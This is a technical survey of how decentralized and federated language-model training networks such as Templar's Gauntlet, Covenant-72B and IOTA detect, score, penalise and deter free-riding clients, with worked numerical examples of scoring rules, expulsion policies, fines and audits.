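In some networks, anyone can register, help train a shared language model and get paid in cryptocurrency, whereas a consortium picks its members, and Google and Meta decide which phones run their software. The largest active open network that Epoch AI could find for *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) was Templar, which the company Covenant AI ran on the Bittensor blockchain.

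Bittensor consists of subnets, each a marketplace for one kind of work. It calls clients miners, and validators, who stake tokens, score the miners' work in place of a server. According to Lui and Sun's *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), 41% of each subnet's new tokens go to miners, 41% to validators and 18% to the subnet's creator.

A consortium can identify its members and sue them, but an open network identifies participants only by their blockchain entries, and one operator can register several times. Free-riders also have a different motive. Covenant AI publishes its models, so nobody has to take part to get one, and free-riders want the payment instead.

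Checking clients is easier in one respect, because they train on public web text. The validator can hold the same text, assign portions of it and measure what each client did with its portion, which would be impossible with private hospital records. Because the portions are random samples of the same collection, honest updates also differ much less than with non-IID data. However, each client stores its update in a cloud folder that every other client can read, so a free-rider can copy a finished update in the same round.

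### How Gauntlet scores a client

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe Gauntlet, Templar's scoring system. Clients return "pseudo-gradients", which are updates compressed to their most important values. Each round works as follows:

1. Each client receives its own portion of the text. It must train on that portion and may train on more.
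2. It uploads its update in a short window at the end of the round. The validator ignores updates that arrive early or late.
3. The validator runs cheap checks on many clients. It looks at whether an update arrived in the window and has the right format, and whether the client still holds the current global model.
4. For a few randomly chosen clients, it measures the model's loss on random text before and after applying that client's update alone. The drop in loss is the client's gain.
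5. It measures the gain again on the client's assigned portion and compares the two.
6. It ranks the clients it tested by their gain on random text, and adjusts a long-term rating for each of them.

For the check in step 3, each client sends two values from every block of parameters in its copy of the model. The validator calculates

sync score = average of |validator's value − client's value| / α

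where α is the learning rate. The combined update moves each parameter up or down by α, so the result is roughly the number of rounds by which the client is out of step. The limit is 3.

The gain in step 4 is

L(θ) − L(θ − β·Δ)

where L is the loss, θ is the global model, Δ is the client's update and β is a step size. Lidin and colleagues set β below the learning rate, because one client's update is noisier than the average of many.

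Step 5 exposes copying. Training on a passage lowers the loss on that passage more than on other text, so an honest client should gain most on its own portion. A copied update has no such advantage on the copier's portion, and neither does a replay of the previous round. The validator keeps a running average μ for each client:

μ ← γ·μ + (1 − γ)·(+1 or −1)

The validator adds the +1 when the gain on assigned text is larger and the −1 when it is smaller. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the average changes. Each time a client fails one of the low-compute checks, the validator multiplies that client's μ by 0.75.

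The rating in step 6 comes from OpenSkill, a system for rating players in multiplayer games. Lidin and colleagues use it because a client's gain varies a lot from round to round, while the ranking of clients within a round is much steadier. Ratings also work well when a validator can test only a few clients at a time.

A client's score is μ times its rating. To turn scores into payment, the validator subtracts the lowest score from each one, squares the results and divides each by their total. The updates from the 15 highest-scoring clients are averaged into the model with equal weight. Other clients can still earn money, but their updates don't affect the model.

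### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented, including γ = 0.9. Client A's update lowers the loss on random text from 3.200 to 3.190, a gain of 0.010, and on A's assigned text from 3.210 to 3.195, a gain of 0.015. Because the gain on assigned text is larger, A's μ rises from 0.60 to 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64. With a rating of 30, A's score is 0.64 × 30 = 19.2.

Client B trains on half as much text as A. Client C copies A's update. Client D trains like B but missed the last two upload windows.

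| Client | μ | Rating | Score | Score above lowest | Squared | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.64 | 30 | 19.2 | 17.7 | 313.3 | 54% |
| B | 0.64 | 25 | 16.0 | 14.5 | 210.3 | 36% |
| C (copies A) | 0.05 | 30 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| D (missed two windows) | 0.36 | 25 | 9.0 | 7.5 | 56.3 | 10% |

C has the same rating as A because the copied update lowers the loss on random text just as much. But C's gain on its own portion is smaller than its gain on random text about as often as it is larger, so its μ stays near zero. Squaring makes the differences larger, and without it D would have received 19%.

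Under Gauntlet, a client that trains on less text drops in the rankings and earns less, so there is no need to decide whether B is a free-rider. Detectors that look for signs of training can miss such a client altogether. In a simulation by Lidin and colleagues with three clients, one that trained on 800,000 tokens (word pieces) per round clearly outranked one that trained on 400,000, and one that had fallen three rounds behind quickly lost its rating.

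### How a free-rider could still get paid

A copier's μ fluctuates around zero by chance. With γ = 0.9, it would be above 0.2 about a fifth of the time. At those times, C's score would be at least 6, two-thirds of D's, and C would be paid as long as somebody else scored lower. A γ closer to 1 reduces this noise but makes the validator slower to detect changes in a client's behaviour.

A client would be harder to catch if it copied a good update, trained briefly on its own portion and added the result. Step 5 checks only which gain is larger, not by how much, so the client would have a high rating and a positive μ for a fraction of the work, much like the clients that trained only on the canaries in the FRIDA experiments. Lidin and colleagues report no test of this strategy.

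The page *τemplar* on Learn Bittensor, the network's teaching site, describes miners who do good work at first, then switch off their machines and keep earning from their old scores. The checks that take little compute handle this well. After ten missed rounds, or 14 minutes at 84 seconds per round, the penalties leave a client with under 6% of its μ. A client that uploads copies on time keeps its μ longer. With 100 clients and five tested per round, the validator tests each one about every 28 minutes, and with γ = 0.9 the copier's μ would take about three hours to halve.

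An operator can also register under several names. An update trained on one portion of the data and sent under ten names passes the comparison under only one of them. Lidin and colleagues also square the scores so that someone with ten GPUs will prefer running one strong client to running ten weak ones. This works only if, after the lowest score is subtracted, the strong client's score is more than √10 (about 3.2) times each weak client's. The rating depends on rank, so ten times the hardware may not raise it that much.

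### The first live run

Templar used Gauntlet to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. Anyone could join, and Learn Bittensor puts the number of GPUs at about 200. The validators tested five clients per round.

The finished model performed about as well as one that Lidin and colleagues trained conventionally with 15 workers for the same number of steps. Both models scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage. On PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning, the network's model scored 71.4% and the conventional one 71.9%. The network's loss fell faster during the first half of training, probably because clients trained on more text to earn more. The network may have needed more text for the same result, but Lidin and colleagues can only estimate that it used 100 to 200 billion tokens, compared with 120 billion for the conventional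 model.

Learn Bittensor lists the copying of other miners' updates as a known problem. It also reports that on Christmas Day someone disrupted the whole subnet by sending updates with very large values, and that the developers spent 48 hours fixing it. Gauntlet limits the risk from such large updates by scaling every update to the same length before averaging. Neither source reports how many clients copied updates or how much money they collected.

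### Covenant-72B

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger run on the same subnet, which trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each client was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre GPUs. Each round consisted of 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication.

On average, 24.4 clients submitted an update in each round, and the validator selected 16.9 of them, with a limit of 20. At least 70 different identities contributed over the run. The system aims to have slightly more active clients than places, so that it can replace any that drop out. Participation was still lower than planned, so training needed more steps to get through the planned amount of text, and the developers held the learning rate constant for 13,500 steps in the middle of the run to allow for this.

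The validator therefore left out 31% of submissions, but this isn't a measure of free-riding. The reasons included failed checks, poor quality and suspected copying, and Lidin and colleagues don't say how often each occurred. The limit of 20 may also have excluded some good updates, and any undetected copies would be among the 16.9 submissions the validator kept.

The validator scaled the updates relative to their median length to stop one client from dominating the average. If five updates have lengths of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 1,000, their mean length is about 208 but their median is 10, so the huge update barely affects the reference length used for scaling.

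Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report from early in the run, says that the validator sometimes ran out of memory, which could leave clients out of sync with the global model. Under Gauntlet's rules, such a client fails the sync check and loses part of its score, even though it did nothing wrong. The developers changed the reward rules during the run to reduce the problem. They also shortened the training window when they noticed that clients had become faster, which improved efficiency but removed some of the advantage clients had gained by speeding up.

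The final model was close to two conventionally trained ones of similar size:

| Model | Training tokens | MMLU (exam questions) | ARC-Challenge (school science) | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 1.1 trillion | 67.1% | 56.8% | 80.6% |
| LLM360 K2, 65 billion parameters | 1.4 trillion | 65.5% | 53.8% | 82.9% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 2 trillion | 65.6% | 57.4% | 84.3% |

The models differ in who trained them, their data and their training recipes. Meta released LLaMA-2 in 2023. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest AI data centres had about 300 times as much computing power as Templar's network.

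Both runs produced a usable model, so free-riding didn't ruin either. But the developers never ran the same training without the copying test, so nobody knows how much free-riding Gauntlet prevented. A paid contest called Crusades, which Covenant AI started after the 72B run, suggests that participants do look for loopholes. *Covenant AI's TGIF Recap*, from the Bittensor news site TAO Daily, reports that miners "broke it" within a day.

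### Paying for part of a model

Gauntlet's clients need eight GPUs because each must hold the whole model. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that the company Macrocosmos runs on another Bittensor subnet. IOTA divides the model's layers among the clients. In the forward pass, a client runs text through its layers and sends the intermediate results, called activations, to a client with the next layers. In the backward pass, clients send information about the error the other way, and each client uses it to work out how to change its layers.

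The validator picks a client at random, repeats part of its work and compares the results. The client doesn't know when it is being checked. It then earns a fixed credit for each backward pass it completed successfully, and this credit expires after a set time. For example, if a client earned credit for 40, 50 and 45 passes in three successive checks and the first credit has expired, its payment depends on the remaining 95 passes.

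This resembles the repeated training steps in proof-of-learning, but without the privacy problem, because the text is public. However, the validator can confirm the work only if the client followed the instructions closely, so Quinque and colleagues accept that clients can't improve the training method. Gauntlet, by contrast, rewards any method that lowers the loss.

IOTA also checks how clients average their results. Each pair of clients on the same layer receives one piece of the model to average, so two clients calculate every piece and their answers can be compared. With 50 clients there are 1,225 pieces, 49 per client, and a client that sends false averages disagrees with nearly all its partners. In an illustration with 50 clients, all ten cheats stood out. The method catches false averaging but doesn't show whether a client trained before averaging.

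A third idea, CLASP, sends each piece of text through a random chain of clients and looks for clients whose chains have unusually high losses. The only published test is a simulation with five layers and five clients per layer, in which Quinque and colleagues assumed that a bad client raises the loss by 10%. A free-rider that raises the loss by less would be harder to detect. The first release of IOTA did not include CLASP.

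The payment rule has since changed. Macrocosmos' *Scoring, Rewards & Kicking* says that validators now score activations from the forward pass, not the backward work. They check whether a client's activations are consistent over time, agree with those of other clients on the same layer and look like the product of real training. A client's share of the subnet's budget is its share of all scores in the run, multiplied by the fraction of rewards that the run doesn't destroy and by the run's share of the budget. A hypothetical client with 3% of the scores, in a run that destroys 20% of its rewards and has half the budget, would get 0.03 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.2% of the budget.

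Epoch AI notes that a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. If clients earn nothing extra for the backward pass, about two-thirds of their computation goes unscored, and skipping that pass is an obvious way for a free-rider to save computation. Macrocosmos publishes no results on how often clients try this.

*SENTINEL* (2026) addresses the same problem for models split across clients. It tracks running averages of the activations and gradients that pass between layers and flags clients whose values deviate from them. Across more than 75 kinds of attack, its F1-scores were above 0.9 in realistic settings, but weak attacks could go undetected. This is acceptable for the paper's purposes because weak attacks do little harm to the model. In a network that pays for work, though, a free-rider that does little harm still takes money from the others.

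### Does the money follow the score?

Most of the evidence about these systems comes from their developers. *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (2026), an outside survey, describes Gauntlet as a secure way to reward clients but doesn't test it. Epoch AI considers trust between participants a solvable problem but hasn't examined any particular scoring system. However, *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026), a survey from October, still lists low-overhead payment rules that resist manipulation as an open problem.

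Lui and Sun used independent data, examining 6.7 million daily records from all 64 Bittensor subnets between March 2023 and February 2025. Miners' rewards correlated only weakly with their performance (0.10 to 0.30) and more strongly with the number of tokens they had staked (0.50 to 0.80). Lui and Sun measured performance by the scores validators gave, so it doesn't show directly who trained well. The figures also cover every kind of subnet, not just those that train models, and end before a major change to how Bittensor distributes tokens. Both researchers work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI project. Still, their results show that careful scoring doesn't guarantee that payments will match the scores.

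Validators can also free-ride by copying other validators' published scores instead of testing miners themselves, because they earn more when their scores agree with the stake-weighted median of all validators. *BT Weight Copier* (2024) proposes that validators first commit to their scores and reveal them later, so that copiers have only outdated scores. Without something like this, the checks on miners could end up depending on the few validators that still test them.

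Gauntlet's subnet has since abandoned the mechanism. Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, and The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that the company accused Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of Bittensor and co-author of the Gauntlet paper, of keeping control of the network. Steeves rebuilt the subnet within days. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* quotes Steeves calling the old mechanism "limited" because it forced everyone onto the same hardware. Under the new rule, the client whose model has the lowest loss receives the entire payment until another model beats it. A client that does no training is unlikely to earn anything, but an honest runner-up also earns nothing. Macrocosmos used a similar winner-takes-all rule before IOTA, and Quinque and colleagues say they dropped it because it encouraged clients to hoard their models.

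## What should happen to a client that is flagged, and does that deter free-riding?

Every detector sometimes flags honest clients, so the server needs a response that penalizes free-riders without badly harming honest clients flagged by mistake. Proposed responses range from ignoring a single update to expelling the client permanently.

| Response | What a free-rider loses | What a wrongly flagged honest client loses |
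|---|---|---|
| Leave its update out of one round | Nothing, if it still receives the model | Its influence on one round |
| Lower its weight for several rounds | Nothing, if it still receives the model | Most of its influence on those rounds |
| Lower its reputation | Whatever the reputation buys | The same, until it has rebuilt its reputation |
| Withhold the global model | Later improvements to the model | Later improvements, and the chance to train |
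| Expel it | Later improvements and any future payment | The same, for good |

Nakamura's method uses the mildest response and leaves a flagged update out of that round's average. This protects the other clients, but the free-rider still receives the next global model and even gains from the exclusion. Suppose one of five equally weighted clients returns the model unchanged, and honest training leaves 20% of the error after each round. Including the free-rider's update would leave 36% of the error, while excluding it leaves 20%, so the free-rider receives a better model.

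| Server's response | Free-rider's share of the average | Error left after each round | Rounds until less than 1% remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.36 | 5 |
| Give it a fifth of the normal weight | 4.8% | 0.24 | 4 |
| Leave it out | 0% | 0.20 | 3 |

All five clients receive the same model, so excluding the free-rider's update gives the free-rider a good model two rounds sooner. Exclusion penalizes a free-rider only if the server also pays clients for accepted updates, as Gauntlet does.

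### Lowering a client's weight for several rounds

A free-rider that switches on and off can recover from a one-round exclusion immediately. Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, address this with a short memory. Each client reports its average training loss in every round, and the server calculates

change = |loss in this round − loss in the last round| / loss in the last round

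The server flags a client if its loss changes by a very large amount, which may indicate poisoning. It also flags a client if its loss barely changes while still high, which may indicate free-riding. The loss has to be high because an honest client's loss also stops changing once the model has converged.

When the server flags a client, it sets that client's counter to a fixed number M, then subtracts 1 for each later round without a new flag. The client's update has a reduced weight while the counter is above zero. If M is 3 and the server flags a client in round 10, the client has a reduced weight in rounds 10, 11 and 12, so a client flagged every third round never regains its full weight. The counter also amplifies the effect of errors. If the server wrongly flags an honest client in 5% of rounds, that client has a reduced weight in 14% of them.

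Bhaskar and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits divided unevenly among five clients, one of which reported false losses. After 20 rounds, accuracy was 84% with their method and 41% with ordinary federated averaging. Ordinary averaging doesn't use the reported losses, so false reports alone can't have caused the drop to 41%, and the paper doesn't explain what else did.

The test included no free-riders, and a free-rider could probably defeat the rule easily by reporting a loss that falls by a few percent each round. Even a truthful report might not expose it, because the latest global model's loss on the free-rider's data falls as the other clients train.

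### Reputation scores

A reputation score combines evidence from many rounds. In *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning* (2020), a free-rider's reputation falls during training, and the server isolates the client once the score drops below a threshold. The method caught a free-rider early in training without affecting the model's accuracy, but that free-rider sent random values, which are among the easiest fakes to detect. Choosing the threshold is a key challenge, according to the paper, because a low one lets clients that contribute little stay in the group.

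*Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026) proposes a score that rises slowly and falls quickly. Its effect depends on the ratio of the gain to the loss. Suppose a client gains 1 point when its update passes the server's test and loses 10 when it fails. Its score then rises over time only if it fails in fewer than 1 in 11 rounds (9.1%). At the false positive rates of Nakamura's detector, the average honest client would slowly gain reputation on one dataset (8.8%) and slowly lose it on another (9.7%).

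This reputation score also depends on how closely a client's updates match the group's. Honest clients with unusual data therefore earn trust more slowly, and a free-rider that replays the group's last average update may earn it quickly.

In *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility* (2021), clients gain reputation for good updates and for passing on other clients' updates anonymously. The system rescales the scores, so a client that stops taking part gradually loses its reputation. This discourages clients from training only until they have a good reputation. But a client whose connection fails also loses reputation.

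### Withholding the model

A free-rider that wants the model itself loses something only if the server stops sending it the model. But honest clients need the latest global model to train, so withholding it amounts to suspending the client. The free-rider also keeps every version it has already received. In the example above, the global model's error is below 1% after five rounds even if the server never reacts, so a free-rider suspended from round 6 loses almost nothing.

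The server could instead give a client a worse model. *FACT or Fiction* (Bornstein, Mohamed and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier scheme that weakens the model for any client that contributes less data than it would have used to train alone. The defence by Chen and colleagues goes further by giving flagged clients a separate model. Both approaches fail if another member passes on the good model. An error could also lead a hospital to treat patients with a worse model than it has earned.

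### Expelling honest clients by mistake

Suppose the server wrongly flags each honest client in 5% of rounds, independently from round to round. If it expels clients at the first flag, an honest client has an 8% chance (0.95⁵⁰) of remaining after 50 rounds. A consortium of ten honest hospitals would, on average, lose more than nine members by then.

A rule that requires three flags within ten rounds is much safer. In a given ten rounds, the probability of at least three false flags is

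1 − 0.95¹⁰ − 10·0.05·0.95⁹ − 45·0.05²·0.95⁸ ≈ 0.012

or about 1%. But training that lasts 50 rounds contains 41 overlapping stretches of ten, and the probability that at least one of them contains three false flags is about 11%. With ten honest hospitals, the server would still expel at least one of them about 69% of the time.

These figures assume that errors are spread randomly across clients, but in practice they tend to affect the same client repeatedly. A hospital with unusual patients has unusual data in every round, so if its update looks suspicious in round 5, it will probably look suspicious in round 6. If the server flags one such hospital in half of all rounds and never flags the other nine, the average error rate is still 5%, but that hospital has almost no chance of staying.

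| Rule for expulsion | Flagged at random in 5% of rounds | Unusual data, flagged in 50% of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| First flag, over 50 rounds | 92% | Almost 100% |
| Three flags in a given ten rounds | 1% | 95% |
| Three flags in any ten successive rounds out of 50 | 11% | Almost 100% |

Requiring more flags doesn't solve this problem, because the extra flags repeat the same mistake. A second test with different weaknesses would help more. For example, the server could rerun a few of a flagged client's training steps, a check that doesn't depend on how unusual the client's data are.

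Errors can also cluster in time, like the early false positives in *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy*. The server could delay punishment, but free-riders would then go unpunished in the early rounds.

### What the group loses with the client

*FairRFL* (Augello, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) argues that expelling a client can also hurt people who had nothing to do with its behaviour. If a hospital with rare data is expelled, the model gets worse for patients like its own, including those at hospitals that never took part in training.

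Their paper concerns clients that train but exaggerate their updates to pull the global model towards their own data. It calls these clients "selfish" and distinguishes them from free-riders. The server flags an update if its length is far above the median length, then repairs it by mixing it with the median update until its length is normal.

Augello and colleagues illustrate this with five clients and a two-parameter model. The four honest clients' updates are (0.95, 0.55), (−0.20, 0.90), (−0.60, 0.55) and (−1.20, 0.10). The selfish client's true update is (0.40, 0.90), but it sends (1.39, 1.47), which is repaired to (0.52, 0.96). If all five had been honest, the average update would have been (−0.13, 0.60).

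| What the server does with the exaggerated update | Average | Distance from the honest average |
|---|---|---|
| Uses it as it is | (0.07, 0.71) | 0.23 |
| Leaves it out | (−0.26, 0.53) | 0.15 |
| Repairs it | (−0.11, 0.61) | 0.03 |

In this example, leaving the client out does about two-thirds as much damage as letting it cheat.

The experiments used 50 clients, each with data from only two classes, and up to 30% of them were selfish. With no defence, accuracy fell as low as 18.9%. With FairRFL, accuracy hardly depended on how much the selfish clients exaggerated. The server caught all the selfish clients but also flagged some honest ones. Shortening the honest clients' updates did less harm than excluding them would have, because a shortened update still contains information.

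Repair can't help with a fake update because there is no real training to recover. The length test wouldn't catch most free-riders either, since it flags only long updates and theirs are usually short or normal. But the argument against exclusion applies to any free-rider that has useful data. If hospital C fakes its updates and the consortium expels it, the others lose any chance of learning from its 100 records, so getting C to train would be better for everyone.

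### When the threat of expulsion is enough

Suppose a client saves 2 units by skipping training in one round, and each later round is worth 8 units to it. If the server expels the client with ten rounds left, the client loses 80 units. Skipping benefits the client only if the chance of expulsion is below 2/80, or 2.5%, so a detection chance above that is enough to deter it.

The threat weakens as the end approaches:

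| Rounds left after this one | Loss from expulsion | Detection chance needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 40 | 5% |
| 2 | 16 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 8 | 25% |
| 0 | 0 | Nothing deters |

The threat of exclusion from later rounds can't deter free-riding in the last round. This can also undermine deterrence in earlier rounds. If every client skips the last round, the model doesn't improve in that round, so being excluded from it is no punishment. Then nothing deters clients from free-riding in the round before it, and so on back to the first round. The server can prevent this by withholding the finished model until it has checked the last updates, keeping a deposit until then, or not announcing which round will be the last.

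False positives make deterrence harder, because an honest client also risks expulsion. What matters is how much a fake update adds to that risk. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, prove a general version of this rule. A sanction deters a client if it is larger than

gain from cheating / (detection rate when cheating − detection rate when honest)

Suppose the server expels clients at the first flag, and flags 30% of fake updates and 5% of honest ones. To deter free-riding, the sanction must then exceed 2/(0.30 − 0.05) = 8, so a loss of 80 is more than enough. If the server flags only 7% of fakes, the sanction must exceed 2/(0.07 − 0.05) = 100, so a loss of 80 is too small. With a 5% false positive rate, a loss of 80 deters free-riding only if the server flags more than 7.5% of fakes, compared with 2.5% without false positives.

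Lenient rules also weaken the threat of expulsion. If the server never made errors and expelled clients only after three flags in ten rounds, any client could safely fake two rounds out of every ten.

The calculation also assumes that the client still wants the later models. Han and colleagues study clients that defect by leaving once the model is good enough, and a client like that loses nothing when the server expels it.

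### Cooperation over many projects

The last-round problem disappears if the same organisations expect to keep working together. *Enabling Long-Term Cooperation in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Chen, 2021) analyses a group that trains a new model every week or month without end. In each project, every client chooses how much of its data to use, weighing the model's accuracy against the cost of computing.

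In a single project, clients that value accuracy highly compared with their computing costs use all their data, at most one client uses part of its data, and the rest free-ride. Zhang and colleagues calculate a better arrangement in which most of the free-riders contribute something and everyone's costs fall. The clients enforce it by threatening to all return to their single-project behavior forever if anyone contributes less than agreed. The threat is credible because, once the others act selfishly, each client's best choice is to do the same.

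The threat works if clients care enough about the future. Let d be the value that a client places today on one unit it will receive in the next project. Cooperation holds if, for every client,

d ≥ (cost when cooperating − cost when cheating once) / (cost under punishment − cost when cheating once)

Suppose a client's cost per project is 10 if it cooperates, 8 if it cheats and 18 if it is punished. Cheating then saves it 2 once and adds 8 to its cost in every later project, as in the expulsion example, so d must be at least 2/10 = 0.2. This is a weak requirement, since even a client that values next month's benefits at a fifth of today's meets it.

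In simulations with d = 0.8 and 200 clients, the number of free-riders fell from 137 to one. Total training data rose by at most 82% across the settings, so the 136 clients that stopped free-riding must have used less than 40% of their data on average. Most of them therefore went from contributing nothing to contributing a modest share.

The analysis treats detection as solved. It assumes that the server can verify contributions, for example with trusted hardware, that all clients know how much data the others used, and that their data are of the same kind. With an imperfect detector, permanent punishment could quickly end cooperation. If each of ten honest clients had an independent 5% chance of being falsely accused in each project, there would be about a 40% chance of cooperation collapsing in the first project.

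A server can also try to enforce cooperation on its own by responding to each client's behaviour. *Nothing Wasted* (2021) simulates devices that gradually adopt whatever behaviour benefits them most. When the server used tit-for-tat, which copies the device's previous action, cooperation eventually fell to almost zero. The server also failed to secure cooperation by always cooperating, never cooperating, or repeating whatever had just worked well. The paper's proposed strategy led to full cooperation, whether the device initially cooperated 10% or 90% of the time.

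*A Reliable Vertical Federated Learning Framework for Traffic State Estimation* (2025) studies inspections between parties that hold different information about the same records. One party may shirk, and the other may inspect it and impose a penalty. In most of the simulations, both shirking and inspection fell to nearly zero. This outcome is better than in the FLET game, though inspection presumably can't stop completely here either.

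### Fines and truthful reports

Bornstein and colleagues use fines instead of expulsion. In their model, a client that trains alone on m examples has a total cost of

K/m + c·m

The first term is the model's error, which shrinks with more data, and K is a constant that depends on the task. The second term is the cost of collecting and processing the data, at c per example. The total is lowest at m* = √(K/c). If the other members of a group use M examples, the error becomes K/(m + M), and the client's best choice falls to m* − M, or to zero if M is larger than m*.

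Suppose that K = 1,000 and c = 0.001, so a hospital would use 1,000 examples on its own. If the other hospitals already use 4,000, its best choice is to contribute nothing. Bornstein and colleagues add a fine that grows with the square of the shortfall, and they choose its size so that the total cost is lowest at exactly m*. For one permitted setting, the fine works out as follows:

| Examples used | Model error | Cost of the data | Fine | Total |
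|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.94 | 2.19 |
| 750 | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 1.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| 1,250 | 0.19 | 1.25 | 0.20 | 1.64 |
| 1,000, training alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 2.00 |

Without the fine, the free-rider's total would be only 0.25. With it, free-riding is worse than training alone. But the hospital also pays 0.40, half of the 0.80 it gains by joining, when it does exactly what the server requires. The server can choose a different share.

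A client can lower its fine by exaggerating its costs. If the hospital claims that each example costs 0.004, the server expects only 500 examples from it. The full mechanism, FACT, discourages this with a contest. Every client first pays the server a fee equal to the client's gain from joining. After training, the server randomly sorts the clients into groups of three, and the client with the middle reported cost in each group wins about three times the average fee. The other two end up no better off than if they had trained alone.

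A client wins with probability 2F(1 − F), where F is the share of clients with lower costs than the one it reports. This probability is highest, at 50%, when the reported cost is the median. Bornstein and colleagues assume that clients know nothing about each other's costs, so each client regards its own cost as typical and expects the best chance of winning if it reports that cost truthfully.

This assumption is doubtful in the paper's main example, a small hospital that belongs to a consortium and finds data unusually hard to collect. The hospital probably knows that its costs are high. If 90% of the others have lower costs, it wins only 18% of the time by reporting honestly, and it would win more often by reporting a lower, more typical cost.

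In experiments with 16 clients, FACT cut the average total cost to as little as a third of the cost of training alone for CIFAR-10 photos, and a quarter for handwritten digits. With ten simulated hospitals training a model to diagnose skin cancer, it cut the cost by 66%. Clients also did best when they reported their costs truthfully, but the simulated contests assumed the condition that favours truthfulness, because they drew rival costs from a range centred on each client's true cost.

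To set the fine, FACT also needs to know how much data each client really used. It deals with clients that lie about their costs, but a free-rider that fakes its update is lying about its training.

### Deciding whom to audit

A server with limited resources can check only some clients. Kim and colleagues treat choosing which ones to audit as a problem of diminishing returns. Suppose auditing hospital A would prevent 10 units of harm, B 9 and C 6, but A and B have the same owner, so auditing both would prevent only 12. If the server can audit only two hospitals, it should choose A and then C, because C would add 6 and B only 2. When returns diminish in this way, always picking the audit that adds the most prevents at least 63% as much harm as the best possible selection. The server must first estimate how much harm each audit would prevent, which may be harder than choosing among them.

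Kim and colleagues measure the harm with a "price of gaming", the share of the achievable benefit that is lost when some clients aim for a good score instead of a good model. In a simulation where 30% of clients did this, the price was 66%. They describe this as hard for an operator to notice, but the published score fell from 0.95 to 0.36, almost as far as the true benefit. Making the sanctions five times as strong lowered the price only from 67% to 64%.

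Their experiment with real training, on images of clothing, is a better example of hidden harm. The server published a score for five of the ten classes, and nine of the 30 clients stopped training on the other five. Accuracy on the published classes rose from 86.8% to 97.2%, and overall accuracy rose slightly, but accuracy on the other classes fell from 89.8% to 86.2%, a price of gaming of 4%. These clients trained only on the data that counted toward the score, much like a free-rider that does just enough to pass a test.

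Kim and colleagues then checked whether a server could estimate how much the group was losing by auditing only some clients. When it audited 10% of them, the estimate typically varied by 2.2 percentage points between random selections, compared with 0.6 points when it audited 50%. At each audit level, the server wrongly judged one of six scenarios to be above a 5% danger line and missed none that were above it. The audits did not identify the clients responsible for the loss.

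Sanctions can also be so strong that they discourage useful cooperation. Kim and colleagues claim that some level of sanction always deters harmful behaviour without this effect, but their proof doesn't show that such a level exists. Suppose that cheating gains a client 2 and raises its risk of detection by 25 percentage points, so the sanction must be above 8 to deter it. Two hospitals in the same city could each gain 1 by preparing their data together, but their updates would then look alike, which raises their risk of a false accusation by 20 points. They will stop cooperating if the sanction is above 5, so no sanction can deter the cheating without also ending their cooperation.

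### Clients that can do without the model

The threat of expulsion deters a client only if the global model is better than the one it already has. *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation* (Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues, 2026) simulates clients that test the global model on their own data in every round and take part only if it outperforms their own model.

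With non-IID data, this led to collapse under ordinary federated averaging. Many clients stayed away because the first global models worked poorly for them. The server then had fewer updates, so the next model was worse and more clients left, until participation was below 12%. Kim and colleagues call the same danger a tipping point, and suggest that the server switch to a more cautious policy when participation starts to fall.

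FedUCA, a method by Yashwanth and colleagues, adjusts each client's weight in the average. A client's accuracy usually improves as its weight increases, up to a point. Each client estimates this relationship and sends the server a summary, together with the lowest accuracy it will accept. The server then looks for weights that satisfy as many clients as possible.

To leave a margin for error, the server plans with several sets of weights at once. Suppose a hospital demands 74% accuracy and would get 70% with a weight of 0.1, 76% with 0.2 and 78% with 0.3. The server can plan with weights of 0.1 and 0.3, which give an average accuracy of 74%, and then use the average weight of 0.2, which gives the hospital 76%, two points more than it demanded. On CIFAR-10, planning with five sets of weights instead of one raised participation from 29% to 53%.

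The table shows the accuracy of the global model when clients could refuse to take part. In the middle row, all clients had to take part in the first five rounds.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Clothing images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 16.6% | 4.1% | 53.3% |
| Federated averaging after five compulsory rounds | 47.7% | 33.5% | 77.6% |
| FedUCA | 66.9% | 42.5% | 83.2% |

FedUCA kept 51% to 54% of clients in training, a large improvement over ordinary averaging. A model that suits more clients also gives them more to lose from expulsion.

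However, the method assumes that clients report their curves and thresholds truthfully, although a client could gain weight by demanding more than it needs. It also leaves out the cost of computing. *Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents* (2025) includes the cost of effort and proposes paying clients by a score instead of by the accuracy of the shared model. Free-riding is then no longer a stable outcome, but if effort costs too much, the stable outcome is that nobody takes part. In FedUCA's simulations, every client that accepts the global model goes on to train it. A real client could accept the global model because it is better than the client's own, then send back a fake update.
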